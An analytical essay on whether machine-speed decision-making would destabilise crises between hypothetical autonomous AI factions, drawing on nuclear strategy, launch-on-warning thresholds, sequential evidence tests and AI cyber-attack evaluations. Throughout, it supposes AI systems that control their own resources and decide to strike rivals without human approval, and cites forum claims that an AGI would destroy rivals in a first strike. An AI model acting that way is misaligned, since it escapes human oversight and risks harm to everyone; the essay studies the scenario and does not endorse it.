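# Machine-speed decisions and crisis stability between autonomous AI factions

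## AI factions, crises and the worry about speed

An AI faction is one or more artificial intelligence (AI) systems that share a goal, control their own resources and act against rivals without human approval. Crisis stability is the degree to which neither side in a crisis gains by attacking first or in haste. Writers on war and on advanced AI have begun to consider the two together. One question is whether an attack would be more likely in a conflict between two such factions if each made decisions faster than any person could follow.

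No such factions exist. AI agents in late 2026, meaning AI systems that pursue a task through many steps on a computer, can work in teams and complete long pieces of software work without a person approving each step. They do not control their own resources, because they run on machines that companies own and can switch off. Claims about how factions would behave are therefore inferences from other cases, such as nuclear crises, financial markets and simulations with language models, and can be trusted only as far as those cases resemble AI factions.

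### Two factions and an unexplained signal

Two hypothetical AI factions, A and B, each control data centres and the communication lines between them. Each can disable part of the other's hardware, by breaking into it or by cutting its power, but neither can count on disabling all of it. They have different goals and compete for the same electricity and chips, yet both would rather not fight. A then detects that several of B's data centres have dropped off the network and that B is copying large amounts of data to distant sites. A cannot explain this. B may be doing maintenance, or it may be moving what it values out of reach before it attacks.

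A handles the signal through its decision loop, the repeated cycle of sensing, interpreting, deciding and acting. Armed forces often add human ratification to that cycle, meaning that a person must approve an action before the system carries it out. *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre, 2016), a report for the think tank Center for a New American Security, describes three arrangements. With a human "in the loop", the machine stops and waits for approval. With a human "on the loop", it carries on unless a supervisor halts it. With the human "out of the loop", nobody can watch the machine and step in before it finishes. A and B have no operator, so humans are out of the loop in the fullest sense.

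Whether A has reason to hurry depends first of all on its first-strike advantage, which is how much better off it is if it attacks first than if B does. Suppose A keeps 100 units of computing capacity if nobody attacks, 70 if it attacks first and 40 if B does. Its first-strike advantage is 70 minus 40, or 30 units. Peace is still the best outcome, so A attacks only if it thinks peace is probably already lost. If A kept 40 units whoever attacked first, it would lose nothing by waiting to see what B was doing, however alarming the signal.

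These ideas, including the worry about speed, come from nuclear strategy. *Ballistic Missile Defense Technologies*, a 1985 study by the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, defined crisis stability as the degree to which the character of the two sides' forces might reduce the incentive to start using nuclear weapons in a crisis. It described a weapon as destabilising if it added a significant incentive to attack, particularly to "attack quickly before there is much time to collect reliable information".

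The definition covers two pressures that can vary independently, the advantage of striking first and the urgency of acting. A might have a large first-strike advantage but a whole day to find out what B is doing, or a small advantage but believe that its chance to act will end within seconds. Faster decisions do not necessarily push both pressures in the same direction.

The Office of Technology Assessment also described how a leader would decide whether to strike first. His incentive to do so grew as he saw less chance of avoiding war altogether and more advantage in striking first instead of second. The Office proposed reducing that advantage for both sides, chiefly with weapons that could survive an attack and hit back, such as missiles on submarines at sea. It judged the balance of 1985 "fairly stabilizing" because each superpower could still do devastating damage after absorbing a full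 first strike, so both leaders could take time in a crisis to try to calm things down. On this reasoning, how much time leaders have to think depends partly on whether their forces can survive an attack.

Peaceful rivals may also attack because each fears that the other will. This mutual fear is a separate cause of war and can operate whether decisions are fast or slow.

### From missile warnings to autonomous weapons

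*Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability* (Altmann and Sauer, 2017) notes that during the Cold War, missiles with several independently aimed warheads sharply raised the fear of a first strike. That fear created pressure to launch in the 10 to 30 minutes between the first warning and the arrival of the enemy's warheads. Both superpowers received false warnings of attack, and each time people double-checked and held back. Altmann and Sauer attribute this partly to the flight times, which were just long enough for people to check again.

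Autonomous weapons, which select and engage targets on their own, revived the worry in a new form. Scharre uses the term "damage potential" for the harm a malfunctioning system can do before a human operator can correct it. That harm depends on the task, the surroundings and the delay before correction, and a faster machine does more damage during the same delay. His civilian example is the stock market "flash crash" of May 2010, in which trading algorithms reacting to one another at least deepened a sudden fall in prices. Regulators can halt trading on an exchange, but Scharre points out that no arbiter can call "time out" in a war. Writing in Foreign Policy (2018), he called the military counterpart a "flash war", meaning escalation between automated systems that is over before anyone outside can intervene.

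The political scientist Michael Horowitz distinguished two easily confused properties of autonomous weapons. According to GovAI's *Michael C. Horowitz on When Speed Kills*, a summary of one of his talks, these weapons may operate faster and may also reduce human control over battlefield decisions. A weapon could have either property without the other. AI factions are by definition not under human control, so only speed varies.

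Altmann and Sauer took the argument furthest. They imagine a severe political crisis in which two swarms of armed drones sit close together. The control software must respond to signs of attack within a split second, because a side that hesitates may lose its swarm. Sunlight mistaken for a rocket flame, a sudden move by the other side or a malfunction could start the shooting. They also think competition will push militaries into this position. In March 2016 the US deputy defence secretary, Robert Work, said that the United States would not delegate lethal authority to machines, except for things faster than human reaction, such as cyber warfare. But he conceded that a rival more willing to delegate might force it to reconsider. Altmann and Sauer conclude that "some remainder of human slowness is a good thing" when strategic stability is under threat.

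This mechanism is plausible, but the argument for it rests on analogy. No two such swarms had faced each other when Altmann and Sauer wrote, and their evidence for runaway escalation comes from markets and online shops. They also accept that the mechanism requires both sides to have comparable weapons.

Horowitz returned to the subject in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (2026), which lays out both sides of the debate about nuclear-armed states. The case for alarm is that if AI speeds up conventional war, leaders may fear losing before they have time for a reasoned decision about nuclear weapons. They might then adopt launch-on-warning, which means responding to a reported attack before it arrives and damage confirms it, or give subordinates launch authority in advance. Time pressure also makes people rely on quick, intuitive judgement.

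Horowitz, however, observes that many of the alarming scenarios require states to act against their own interests. Leaders dislike limiting their own choices about escalation, and militaries want systems that work. He thinks the outcome depends on how confident states are that they could retaliate after an attack, since confident states have little reason to take dangerous risks with AI. He describes the evidence on how militaries will integrate AI into nuclear systems as nascent at best, and there is even less evidence on AI factions.

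### When the AI systems are the parties

The literature on autonomous weapons treats the machine as a tool whose owner is responsible for it but slower than it is. The danger is that the weapon can act many times before its owner works out what has happened. An AI faction has no such owner, and the system that judges a rival faction's signal is the same one that would launch the attack, or one that runs just as fast.

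Without a human decision-maker, A loses an independent check, such as the one a Soviet officer provided in 1983 when he dismissed a computer's report of five incoming missiles. But A also no longer depends on someone too slow to respond to a fast weapon. An argument based on the gap between human and machine speed therefore cannot simply be applied to A. The relevant comparison is between how fast A can think and how fast B's attack could take effect.

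The meaning of failure also changes. Scharre defines it as a loss of effective control, in which the system stops behaving as its operator intended, and this cannot happen to a faction with no operator. Such a faction can still malfunction, or it can misread B and then do exactly what it intends. The second failure matters most in the example because both sides would regret the war that followed.

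Most writing on conflict between advanced AI systems is in draft papers and forum posts, and its conclusions depend heavily on its assumptions. The boldest claims come from an Effective Altruism Forum essay by the pseudonymous A. Nobody about artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can handle any intellectual task. The essay argues that an AGI that found a rival would destroy it in a single strike too fast for any defence, and that if even one AGI behaved this way, every other AGI would have to strike first. It offers no model or experiment to support these claims.

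Its reasoning also undercuts the idea that AI factions would act hastily, since the decision to launch a strike may take a very long time even though the strike itself is fast. In A. Nobody's account, the attacker maps every copy of its rival before striking, because an AGI can keep backups, and delays if it cannot confirm that the strike will destroy them all. In the running example, faction A cannot confirm this because it can disable only part of B's hardware.

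The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein offer something more exact in a draft on whether one superintelligent AI or several would end up shaping the future. In their simplest model one AGI begins its development first and prepares an attack, while a second prepares a defence. Let AT be the time needed to plan and execute the attack, DT the time needed for the defence, and LT the lag between the two starting dates. The time each takes to develop to the point where it can act is the same for both, so it cancels out. The first AGI eliminates the second whenever

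AT < LT + DT.

Suppose the attack takes 30 days to prepare and the defence takes 10, but work on the defence starts 15 days later. The defence is ready on day 25, and the second AGI survives. If both sides work ten times faster but the 15-day lag stays the same, the attack is ready on day 3 and the defence on day 16, so the second AGI is lost. If the lag also shrank tenfold, the second AGI would still survive. In this model, then, speed favours the attacker only when some other delay, here the head start, does not shrink in proportion.

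Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein assume that fast AIs would choose to attack, so their model cannot show that they would. They state openly that their attacker strikes as soon as it can and that they rule out bargaining. They add to the debate a way of comparing durations, which is part of A's problem.

*When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?*, a series of posts by Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni (2022), is mainly about bargaining. One part, Clifton's *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, starts from the old puzzle of why rational parties would fight when some other outcome would leave all of them better off. One cause is private information. Each side knows things about its own strength and resolve that the other can only guess at, and has reasons to hide them. Another is that the parties may be unable to make a binding promise of peace. They may also miscoordinate,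 for instance by committing themselves to demands that cannot all be met.

AGIs might be better than states at removing the first two causes. Clifton suggests that they could make copies of themselves and let the copies inspect one another, with each copy reporting back only what the parties need to reach a bargain. Human governments have no equivalent because they cannot copy themselves.

But Clifton does not expect this to work every time. Systems might acquire the means to start a destructive conflict well before they learn to inspect one another. A faction under threat may think it has too little time to build a more transparent successor. Some facts about a rival's willingness to fight may be too hard to compute or verify at any speed. And even two fully open sides may make incompatible demands if they commit to them before learning what the other has done. The second obstacle applies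 directly to A, which can use these tools to settle the question peacefully only if it finishes before any attack by B takes effect.

People disagree about how speed should affect A's response to its unexplained signal. Some argue that it forces A to attack hastily, because B could disable much of A's hardware almost as soon as it decided to, so A can't wait for an explanation, and no human has to approve its strike. Others argue that speed gives A time to check. If A can do in a minute the analysis that would take a human staff a week, then even a short warning lets it search its records, test the innocent explanations, question B and examine any proof B offers, and a faction that would rather not fight has good reason to use that time.

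## How much time a faction has to decide

The two views are based on different kinds of attack. A has much more time to work out what B is doing if the threat is a missile than if hostile software is already running on A's machines. Whether fast reasoning gives A enough time to decide without rushing therefore depends on the kind of attack.

### The time budget

A's clock starts when B's attack starts and stops when the attack has done its damage. A cannot spend the whole interval thinking. Its sensors take time to register the attack, messages take time to pass between its sites, and its response takes time to work. Subtracting these overheads leaves the decision time, which is the clock time for judgement between the first warning and the last moment at which a response can still work:

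decision time = time to damage − detection time − message time − response time.

Armed forces that require human approval must also subtract the time it takes from the time they have to decide. Altmann and Sauer point out that a weapon that does not wait for an operator's signal therefore has an edge over a remotely controlled rival.

Thinking capacity is how much reasoning fits into the decision time:

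thinking capacity = decision time × reasoning speed.

Suppose that A reasons 1,000 times as fast as a person, a figure chosen for easy arithmetic and well above the one measured speed-up described below. B fires a missile at one of A's data centres, and the flight takes 30 minutes. A needs 5 minutes to detect the missile and 5 to launch its response, while message time is too small to matter. That leaves A 20 minutes to decide, which is equivalent to 20,000 minutes, or about 14 days, of human thought. *Prove It Before You Use It* (Falcone, Cefalu and colleagues, 2023) gives similar figures for the United States, with a launch sequence that takes at least 5 of the 30 minutes.

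Suppose B attacks through the network instead and disables A's machines in 2 seconds. Detection, messages and response take 1 second. In the remaining second, A can do as much thinking as a human does in 1,000 seconds, or about 17 minutes.

| Attack | Time to damage | Overheads | Decision time | Thinking capacity at 1,000 times human speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missile | 30 minutes | 10 minutes | 20 minutes | about 14 days |
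| Network attack | 2 seconds | 1 second | 1 second | about 17 minutes |

A human leader facing the same missile would have 20 minutes to think. A faction facing the network attack has the equivalent of 17 minutes of human thinking, slightly less than the leader, because it reasons 1,000 times faster but its decision time is 1,200 times shorter. In general, the amount of thinking a faction can do shrinks only if decision time falls by a larger factor than reasoning speed rises. Fast reasoning therefore lets A think much more before responding to a slow weapon, but little or no more if the weapon has sped up as much as A has.

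Overheads matter most when the attack takes only slightly longer than they do. If the network attack took 1.1 seconds instead of 2, A's decision time would fall from 1 second to 0.1 seconds, and its thinking capacity from 17 minutes to less than 2. If the attack took 1 second or less, A would have no decision time, however fast it reasoned. Better sensors could help by reducing the overheads. With overheads of half a second, A would have 25 minutes of thought against the original 2-second attack.

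### Weapon speed and decision speed

A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum drew a similar distinction when discussing *Risks from autonomous weapon systems and military AI* (Ruhl, 2022), a report for philanthropic donors. The reader argued that flash wars should occur only where the speed of decisions limits escalation more than the speed of weapons does, as in short-range fighting, cyber war, propaganda battles and the use of directed-energy weapons such as lasers. In these cases, the side that decides sooner also does its damage sooner.

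Nuclear missiles are different because they take time to reach their targets. The reader saw only two reasons to respond faster than the enemy's missiles require: to lose fewer forces or to retaliate more effectively. Neither seemed worth much compared with the danger of acting on a false alarm. The reader also favoured automation that adds sensors and combines their data, since this would improve decisions and allow more time to make them. Such automation shortens the detection time in the time budget.

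Ruhl agreed that physics limits the speed of war but replied that a fast fight can set off a slow one. A cyber flash war might accidentally spread to the systems that control a state's nuclear weapons, and the state might then mistake the intrusion for preparation for a first strike.

The reply is a good one, but the danger it describes is only partly a shortage of time. Suppose A's and B's software clash for a few seconds, disabling some of the sensors A uses to detect missiles. A missile would still take 30 minutes to arrive. If A now needs 15 minutes to detect one instead of 5, its decision time falls to 10 minutes. At the assumed speed, that still allows about a week of thought, but A would be reasoning from poor evidence.

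The same problem limits what A can do with its 14 days of thinking in the ordinary missile case. In two weeks, a human staff could send an inspector, wait for a satellite to pass over or hold several rounds of talks. A can do two weeks of reasoning, but only 20 minutes pass in the outside world, and thinking faster does not make a second radar reading arrive sooner. Extra thinking capacity is therefore most useful when A already has the evidence but has not yet worked out what it means.

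### How long an AI-run attack takes

The 2-second network attack is a stylised case. The best source for a measured one is the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests how well AI models can break into simulated company networks. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) covers its hardest such network so far, in which AISI had not deliberately left a way in. Both Astra models, made by OpenAI, compromised the network in every completed run without human help, while OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

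These intrusions took hours. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, with a median time of 15.4 hours and a minimum of 5 hours 18 minutes. Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, with a median of 42.6 hours. The conditions favoured the attacker because AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a set-up error gave the models extra access at the start. A real rival would probably fight back, and it is unclear whether attack or defence would then prevail.

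Progress has still been quick. In April 2026 AISI reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had become the first model to complete an easier simulation, a 32-step attack on a weakly defended network, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second, and neither model faced active defences.

An attacker can spend 15 hours finding a way in and gaining control, then do the damage in 2 seconds. A's decision time depends on when it notices the attack. If it detects B's intrusion in the first few minutes, it has most of the 15 hours. If it notices only when its machines begin to fail, it has the single second of the stylised case. These decision times differ by a factor of more than 50,000, far more than any plausible difference in reasoning speed, so A would usually gain more from watching its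 own networks closely than from thinking faster.

Faster reasoning would shorten an intrusion but not a missile's flight. AISI found that the models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, so much of the time went on reasoning. If both factions reasoned ten times faster, B might break in after an hour and a half instead of 15 hours, but A could still do about as much thinking before the break-in. If only B sped up, A would lose about nine tenths of that thinking. The factions' relative speed therefore matters most, until delays that do not shrink, such as the travel time of signals, take up most of the time available.

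### Physical limits

Light travels through glass fibre at about 200,000 kilometres per second, and the most distant points on the Earth's surface are about 20,000 kilometres apart. A signal therefore takes roughly 100 milliseconds to travel between them, and a message and its reply take about 200. Real cables do not run straight, so actual times are longer.

A person would barely notice these delays, but to a faction that reasons 1,000 times as fast, a 200-millisecond exchange is like waiting more than three minutes for a reply. With 1 second to decide, A's sites on opposite sides of the world could exchange at most five questions and answers. A faction that spreads its hardware widely to make it harder to destroy also takes longer to reach agreement among its sites. It could let each site act alone, but then one site's mistake could commit the whole faction.

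B's order to attack takes just as long to cross the world, unless B has already planted software on A's machines and set it to act at a fixed time. In that case only A is delayed, because it has to coordinate a response to an attack it did not expect.

### Computational limits

Language models, which run most of today's AI agents, write one token (a piece of text averaging about three quarters of a word) at a time. Each token depends on the ones before it, and the chips must read the model's parameters from memory again to produce it. Memory speed therefore limits how fast a model can reason, as does the time chips need to synchronise with one another.

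*Efficient LLM Inference* (Davies, Crago and colleagues, 2025) estimates how fast this process could become. Meta's Llama 3 405B, a large openly available model, could generate about 750 tokens per second for a single user on 128 chips with 2025 memory technology. Faster memory could raise this to between 1,500 and 2,800, but going beyond 10,000 would require smaller models, shorter inputs or new algorithms. The estimates come from a model of the hardware that leaves out software delays.

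Commercial services usually run much more slowly. *Human-Less LLM Serving* (2026) puts the usual target for interactive use at 50 to 100 milliseconds per token, or 10 to 20 tokens per second. Operators accept this speed because serving many users at once makes better use of the chips. A faction with its own hardware could give up some of that efficiency to run faster.

Measured speeds of AI models in 2026 vary widely. Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models, recorded 69 tokens per second for the fastest version of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. Willison (2026) quotes an OpenAI employee's figure of over 1,200 for GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark, and also describes a chip from the start-up Taalas that runs a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, at 17,000. A person speaks at about 150 words a minute, or about 3 tokens per second, so the three systems produce text about 20, 360 and 5,000 times as fast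 as a person speaks. This comparison is crude because a token is not a unit of thought, and the fastest of the three models is also by far the weakest.

Timing a whole task gives a better comparison. In an AISI test that Digital Today reported, GPT-5.5 spent 10 minutes 22 seconds on a reverse-engineering problem, which required working out how a program functions without its source code. AISI thought a human expert might need about 12 hours, roughly 70 times as long. At that rate, the missile's 20 minutes would equal about 23 hours of human thought, and the network attack's 1 second would equal just over a minute. One task is weak evidence, and the human time is an estimate, but 70 is a safer guess for current models than 1,000.

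A faction could also run many copies of a model side by side, but each copy would write more slowly. Davies and colleagues calculate that the same 128 chips that write 776 tokens per second in one line of reasoning on a short input can instead support about 12,000 lines at 28 tokens per second each, producing over 400 times as much text in total. With 20 minutes to decide, A could have thousands of copies examine thousands of explanations for B's behaviour. With 1 second, each copy would write about twenty words, and none could carry out a long chain of inference, because adding copies does not speed up steps that depend on one another.

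The strongest models are also slow to answer. In Artificial Analysis' *LLM Leaderboard*, the top-scoring system, Claude Fable 5.2 at its maximum setting, takes 198 seconds to begin its answer and 41.5 minutes to complete an average test task. The fastest small models, which do not reason before they reply, begin in 0.2 to 0.7 seconds. A fixed rule, such as "if this sensor reads above that level, cut the connection", can fire within milliseconds. Today's top-scoring system could therefore give a single answer within the missile's 20 minutes but could not finish an average test task, and in the network attack it could not begin to reply in time.

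### Reflex or deliberation

A faction under enough time pressure will therefore have to rely on something simpler than its best reasoning. *Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments* (Wen, Ye and colleagues, 2025) measured how much it might lose by doing so. Language models played three video games, which involved crossing a busy road, steering a snake towards food, and cooking with a partner. The games kept moving while the models thought, and made a default move if a model had not chosen one in time. The researchers measured time in tokens so that the results would not depend on the hardware, and they scored play from 0 to 1.

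Wen and colleagues compared "planning" agents, which reasoned at length before acting, with "reactive" agents, which had to answer before the game's next step. When the researchers cut the time limit from 32,000 tokens per step to 4,000, the planning agents' average score fell from 0.92 to 0.05, while the reactive agents' score held steady. But when the games became harder and the time limit stayed fixed, the reactive agents' score fell from 0.89 to 0.15.

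The planning agents failed largely because their information went out of date. In one game, the snake kept moving while the agent planned from its earlier position, and the finished plan drove it into a wall. A faction could make the same mistake on a larger scale if it reasoned carefully about where B's forces were a moment ago. Stopping the reasoning at the deadline did not solve the problem, since unfinished reasoning may not contain a decision. A reasoning model stopped this way scored 0.01, while a model that answered without long reasoning scored 0.39.

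Wen and colleagues got better results by running a slow planner and a fast responder side by side and letting the responder read the planner's unfinished reasoning. As time pressure rose, this hybrid's score fell only from 0.90 to 0.58. The hybrid also did best in a test that allowed 6 minutes of real time per step. In the cooking game it scored 0.89, against 0.57 for the reactive agent alone and 0 for the planner alone.

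Training can narrow the gap further. In *Learning to Reason in Real-Time*, Schneider, Schneider and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model on two similar games. A version trained without deadlines lost at least 97 per cent of its reward under the greatest time pressure, when the game moved on after every 50 tokens. A version trained under gradually tightening deadlines, and shown each change in the game while still reasoning, lost only 18 per cent on the kinds of task it had practised. Even under the greatest time pressure, it matched or beat a model that acted without reasoning. A model running at 69 tokens per second writes 50 tokens in less than a second, so a well-trained system might do some useful reasoning even within the network attack's decision time.

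This weakens the case that time pressure forces a faction to rely on pure reflex, but the training has to resemble the crisis. On a task it had not practised, the trained model's loss under pressure rose to 31 per cent, and the model without reasoning earned on average 28 per cent less than on familiar tasks. A faction may face a serious crisis with a particular rival only once, whereas a game can be replayed thousands of times. Altmann and Sauer argue that militaries cannot test or train beforehand for the way rival swarms would interact. A could practise against a simulation of B, but how much that helped would depend on how accurately A had guessed B's behaviour.

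A could also do its slow thinking before a crisis and store the conclusions as rules. This saves time during the crisis, but only in situations that A has foreseen, and the unexplained signal in the running example is hard because it fits several explanations. A rule that disconnects the threatened machines can take effect as fast as one that strikes back at B, and it gives A time to finish its slower reasoning. If the warning proves false, disconnecting loses A some computing time, while striking starts a war that neither side wanted.

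## When to strike on an unconfirmed warning

Disconnecting the threatened machines may not protect A completely, so A may also have to decide whether to strike back at B before it knows that an attack is real. Striking back at that point is called launch-on-warning. The alternative, riding out the attack, means absorbing it and responding only afterwards. Either choice can be a mistake. The economist Thomas Schelling observed in *The strategy of conflict* (1980) that a warning system may mistake an attacking plane for a seagull or a seagull for an attacking plane. More money might make both errors rarer, but adjusting a given system to make one error less often usually causes it to make the other more often.

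In *Warning Systems and Defense Policy*, Paté‐Cornell and Neu (1985) studied this trade-off for US nuclear forces. They compared four policies, ranging from launch on warning to launch on impact, and calculated the probability of an accidental strike and the probability of being unable to respond under each. A faces the same trade-off when it decides how sure it must be before it strikes.

### The launch threshold

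A's choice depends on three losses, measured against continued peace. Let a be the loss if A responds at once to a real attack, b the loss if it rides out a real attack, and c the loss if it strikes when there is no attack. If A waits and the warning proves false, it loses nothing.

| | B is attacking | B is not attacking |
|---|---|---|
| A strikes at once | a | c |
| A waits | b | 0 |

If the probability of a real attack is p, A expects to lose pa + (1 − p)c by striking and pb by waiting. Striking is better when

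pa + (1 − p)c < pb,

which rearranges to

p > c/(c + b − a).

The right-hand side is the launch threshold, the probability of a real attack above which responding at once is better than waiting.

Suppose a = 40, b = 100 and c = 80, in units that cover everything A cares about, unlike the units of computing capacity used earlier. A loses more from a mistaken strike than from a prompt response to a real attack because the mistaken strike starts a needless war with a rival whose forces are all intact. The threshold is 80/(80 + 100 − 40), or 57%. If A could limit the damage by hitting back after absorbing the attack, b might fall to 50, and the threshold would rise to 80/90, or 89%. If b fell to 40, the same as a, the threshold would be 100%, and A should never strike on warning because striking early would not reduce its losses.

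Daniel Ellsberg, then a RAND analyst, published a similar rule for the United States and the Soviet Union in *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices* (1960). He defined the "critical risk" as the probability of an enemy strike at which striking and waiting are equally good. He assumed that a side that strikes first does equally well whether or not the enemy was about to attack, so a equals c. With the earlier figures of 100 units of computing capacity in peace, 70 after attacking first and 40 after being attacked, A's critical risk is (100 − 70)/(100 − 40), or 50%. Launch-on-warning needs separate values for a and c because B's attack may already be under way when A strikes, and A can then no longer prevent all of the damage.

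Ellsberg used the rule to show how one side's weapons affect the other side's threshold. He considered a plan to put unprotected American missiles in Europe. The missiles would do great damage if fired first, but few would survive a Soviet attack, so they would add little to American retaliation. The Soviet Union would have more to lose by being struck first and the United States more to gain by striking first, so both thresholds would fall. If a threshold fell low enough, even the ambiguous signals that any warning system occasionally produces could make a strike look rational. A would likewise lower B's threshold if it built a weapon that could disable B's hardware only when used before B acted.

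American debates over launch-on-warning were often about the size of b − a, which is what an early strike saves if the attack is real. In a 1979 memorandum described by the National Security Archive (2019), William Odom, a White House military adviser, thought that the warning systems were not good enough and that the American missiles would hit "empty Soviet silos". If he was right about the silos, striking early saved little, so the threshold should have been high even with perfect sensors. Robert McNamara, President Kennedy's defence secretary, preferred to reduce b. By one account he said that the United States would never launch on warning, even if it needed 10,000 missiles to be sure that enough survived.

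Surviving missiles are of little use if nobody can direct them. *Playing for Time on the Edge of the Apocalypse* (Ford, 2010) reports an argument by Bruce Blair, a former missile officer, that both superpowers' command systems were too fragile to manage retaliation after a large attack. Leaders would therefore have felt strong pressure to launch on warning, whatever official policy was. A faction whose hardware survived but whose sites could no longer coordinate would also have a high b.

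The size of c depends partly on whether A can undo its response. An early study for the US National Security Council, also described by the National Security Archive, noted that bombers could be recalled but missiles could not, and questioned whether missiles should ever be launched on a warning alone. A's reversible option is to disconnect the threatened machines. Suppose this loses A 2 units if the warning is false and cuts the loss from a real attack from 100 to 60. The threshold for disconnecting is 2/(2 + 40), or about 5%. Once A has disconnected, a strike that limited the loss to 40 would save only 20 more units, so the threshold for striking rises from 57% to 80%.

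US warning rules also vary with the stakes. *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16* (Hayes, 2026) examines a 2011 US military instruction on missile warning, obtained through a freedom of information request. For short-range missiles aimed at forces in the field, the instruction prioritizes speed and allows more false reports. For an attack on the United States itself, where the response might be nuclear, the warning must be unambiguous. According to the instruction, operators can adjust the rate of false reports, but the potential for them "can never be eliminated".

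### Adding up the evidence

To compare p with the threshold, A has to combine its prior, the probability it gave to an attack before the warning, with the evidence that has arrived since. The evidence comes as separate readings, such as a radar return or a burst of traffic from one of B's sites. For each reading, A estimates the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely the reading would be if B were attacking than if B were not. The natural logarithm of this ratio is the weight of the evidence, measured in nats. A reading that is twice as likely under an attack has a weight of about 0.7 nats, and a reading that is more likely without an attack has a negative weight.

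Logarithms turn multiplication into addition, so A can keep a running total:

log-odds of attack now = log-odds before the warning + sum of the log-likelihood ratios.

The statistician Abraham Wald built the sequential probability ratio test on this total. The test accepts that an attack is under way if the total rises above an upper limit, dismisses the warning if the total falls below a lower limit, and otherwise takes another reading. According to the review of the theory in *Universal tradeoff relation between speed, uncertainty, and dissipation in nonequilibrium stationary states* (2021), Wald introduced the test for independent readings of a single kind, and he and Jacob Wolfowitz later proved it optimal for them. Optimal here means that no other test with the same error rates needs fewer readings on average.

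Wald's test can continue for as long as the evidence stays ambiguous, but A has a deadline. Suppose that under a real attack each reading provides 0.5 nats of evidence on average, and that only six readings arrive before the deadline. Together they provide 3 nats, which multiplies the odds of an attack by about 20. A's prior probability of an attack might be 0.1% in quiet times and 5% in a crisis.

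| Prior | After six readings | After seven | Readings needed to pass 57% | Readings needed to pass 89% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2% | 3% | 15 | 18 |
| 5% | 51% | 64% | 7 | 11 |

Six readings leave A far from certain if it starts from the quiet prior. If it starts from the crisis prior, they raise its confidence to about 51%, and a seventh would raise it to about 64%, above the 57% threshold.

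These figures use average evidence, but real readings vary. In the standard textbook model, where readings follow a bell curve, an average of 0.5 nats implies a standard deviation of 1 nat. Starting from 5%, A would then be over the 57% threshold in about 46% of real attacks after six readings and about 54% after seven. It would also be over the threshold in about 1 in 180 cases without an attack, after either six or seven readings.

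The figures also hold only if the readings are independent. If A's six readings came from only two sources, each repeated three times, they would be worth 1 nat, and the probability of an attack would be about 13%. A faction that missed the repetition would believe it was 51%. A single fault is less likely to make two sensors give false readings if they are physically different kinds. Hayes notes that the US system looks for confirmation from two such kinds, such as satellites that see a missile's heat and radars that track its flight.

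### Why a crisis makes the same signal enough

From the same six readings, A puts the probability of an attack at 2% in quiet times and 51% in a crisis. This is sound reasoning if attacks really are more common in crises, but it also makes false alarms more dangerous then. *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War* (Baum, de Neufville and Barrett, 2018) makes this point about states, which are more likely to believe a false threat and act on it when tension is high.

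American procedures once worked in roughly this way. The *Appendix and Supplement* by Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013) cites Blair's account of the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), which assesses missile warnings for the United States and Canada. In effect, NORAD gave equal weight to satellites, radar and strategic intelligence (general evidence that an attack might be coming). Any two were enough for a high-confidence warning, so in a tense period, when strategic intelligence already pointed to an attack, one faulty sensor could have supplied the second. NORAD also worried that saboteurs might disable its sensors, and in a nuclear crisis it would have counted an unexplained outage as a sign of attack.

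*Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) assumes that the United States and Russia wait for both satellites and radar to report an attack in calm periods, but accept a report from either one in a crisis. In the supplement's central estimates for a long-range missile, American leaders would have about 20 minutes to decide if they relied on one kind of sensor and 15 if they waited for both. Russian leaders would have 16 and 11 minutes, respectively.

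In a crisis, a faction can crudely account for a higher prior probability of attack by requiring less new evidence before it strikes. But if it raises its prior and also lowers its threshold for striking because of the crisis, it counts the same tension twice.

The prior also depends on what each side expects the other to do. In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, Schelling (1958) examined whether two rational players could become more likely to attack because each feared what the other feared. If A thinks B is close to its own threshold, A has to raise its prior, and B may reason the same way about A. Ellsberg thought this interaction mattered most when both sides' critical risks were low.

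### The value of one more reading

The 57% threshold applies at the last moment when A can still respond. Before then, A has a third option, which is to wait for the next reading before deciding.

In the crisis example, A puts the probability of an attack at 51% after six readings. If it has to choose now, it should not strike, because its expected loss is about 59 units if it strikes and 51 if it rides out any attack. If it can see a seventh reading first, and the readings scatter as in the textbook model, its expected loss falls to about 42 units, so the reading is worth nearly 10 units. Even if the delay weakens A's response and raises a from 40 to 60, the expected loss is about 47 units, still below 51.

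Waiting can be right even above the threshold. Suppose the seventh reading brings A's estimate of the chance of an attack to 64%, and an eighth will arrive before the deadline. The expected loss is about 55 units if A strikes at once and about 46 if it waits for the eighth reading and then chooses. A should strike early only if it is so sure of an attack that no likely reading would change its mind. *Optimal Stopping and Worker Selection in Crowdsourcing* (2017) shows, for a different problem, that the upper limit in Wald's test is constant when readings are unlimited but falls towards the end when their number is capped.

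Clerico, Wegel and colleagues (2026), in *Time-sensitive anytime-valid testing*, studied a related problem in which a test must keep false alarms below a fixed rate, and detecting a real effect counts equally at any time up to a deadline but not afterwards. With readings that follow a bell curve, the best test never raises an alarm before the deadline. With yes-or-no readings it sometimes does, but it stays cautious until near the end. When the value of a detection falls steadily with time, the best test takes bigger gambles on early evidence, and if the value falls fast enough, it may never detect some real effects. A's willingness to wait should therefore depend on how quickly delay weakens its response.

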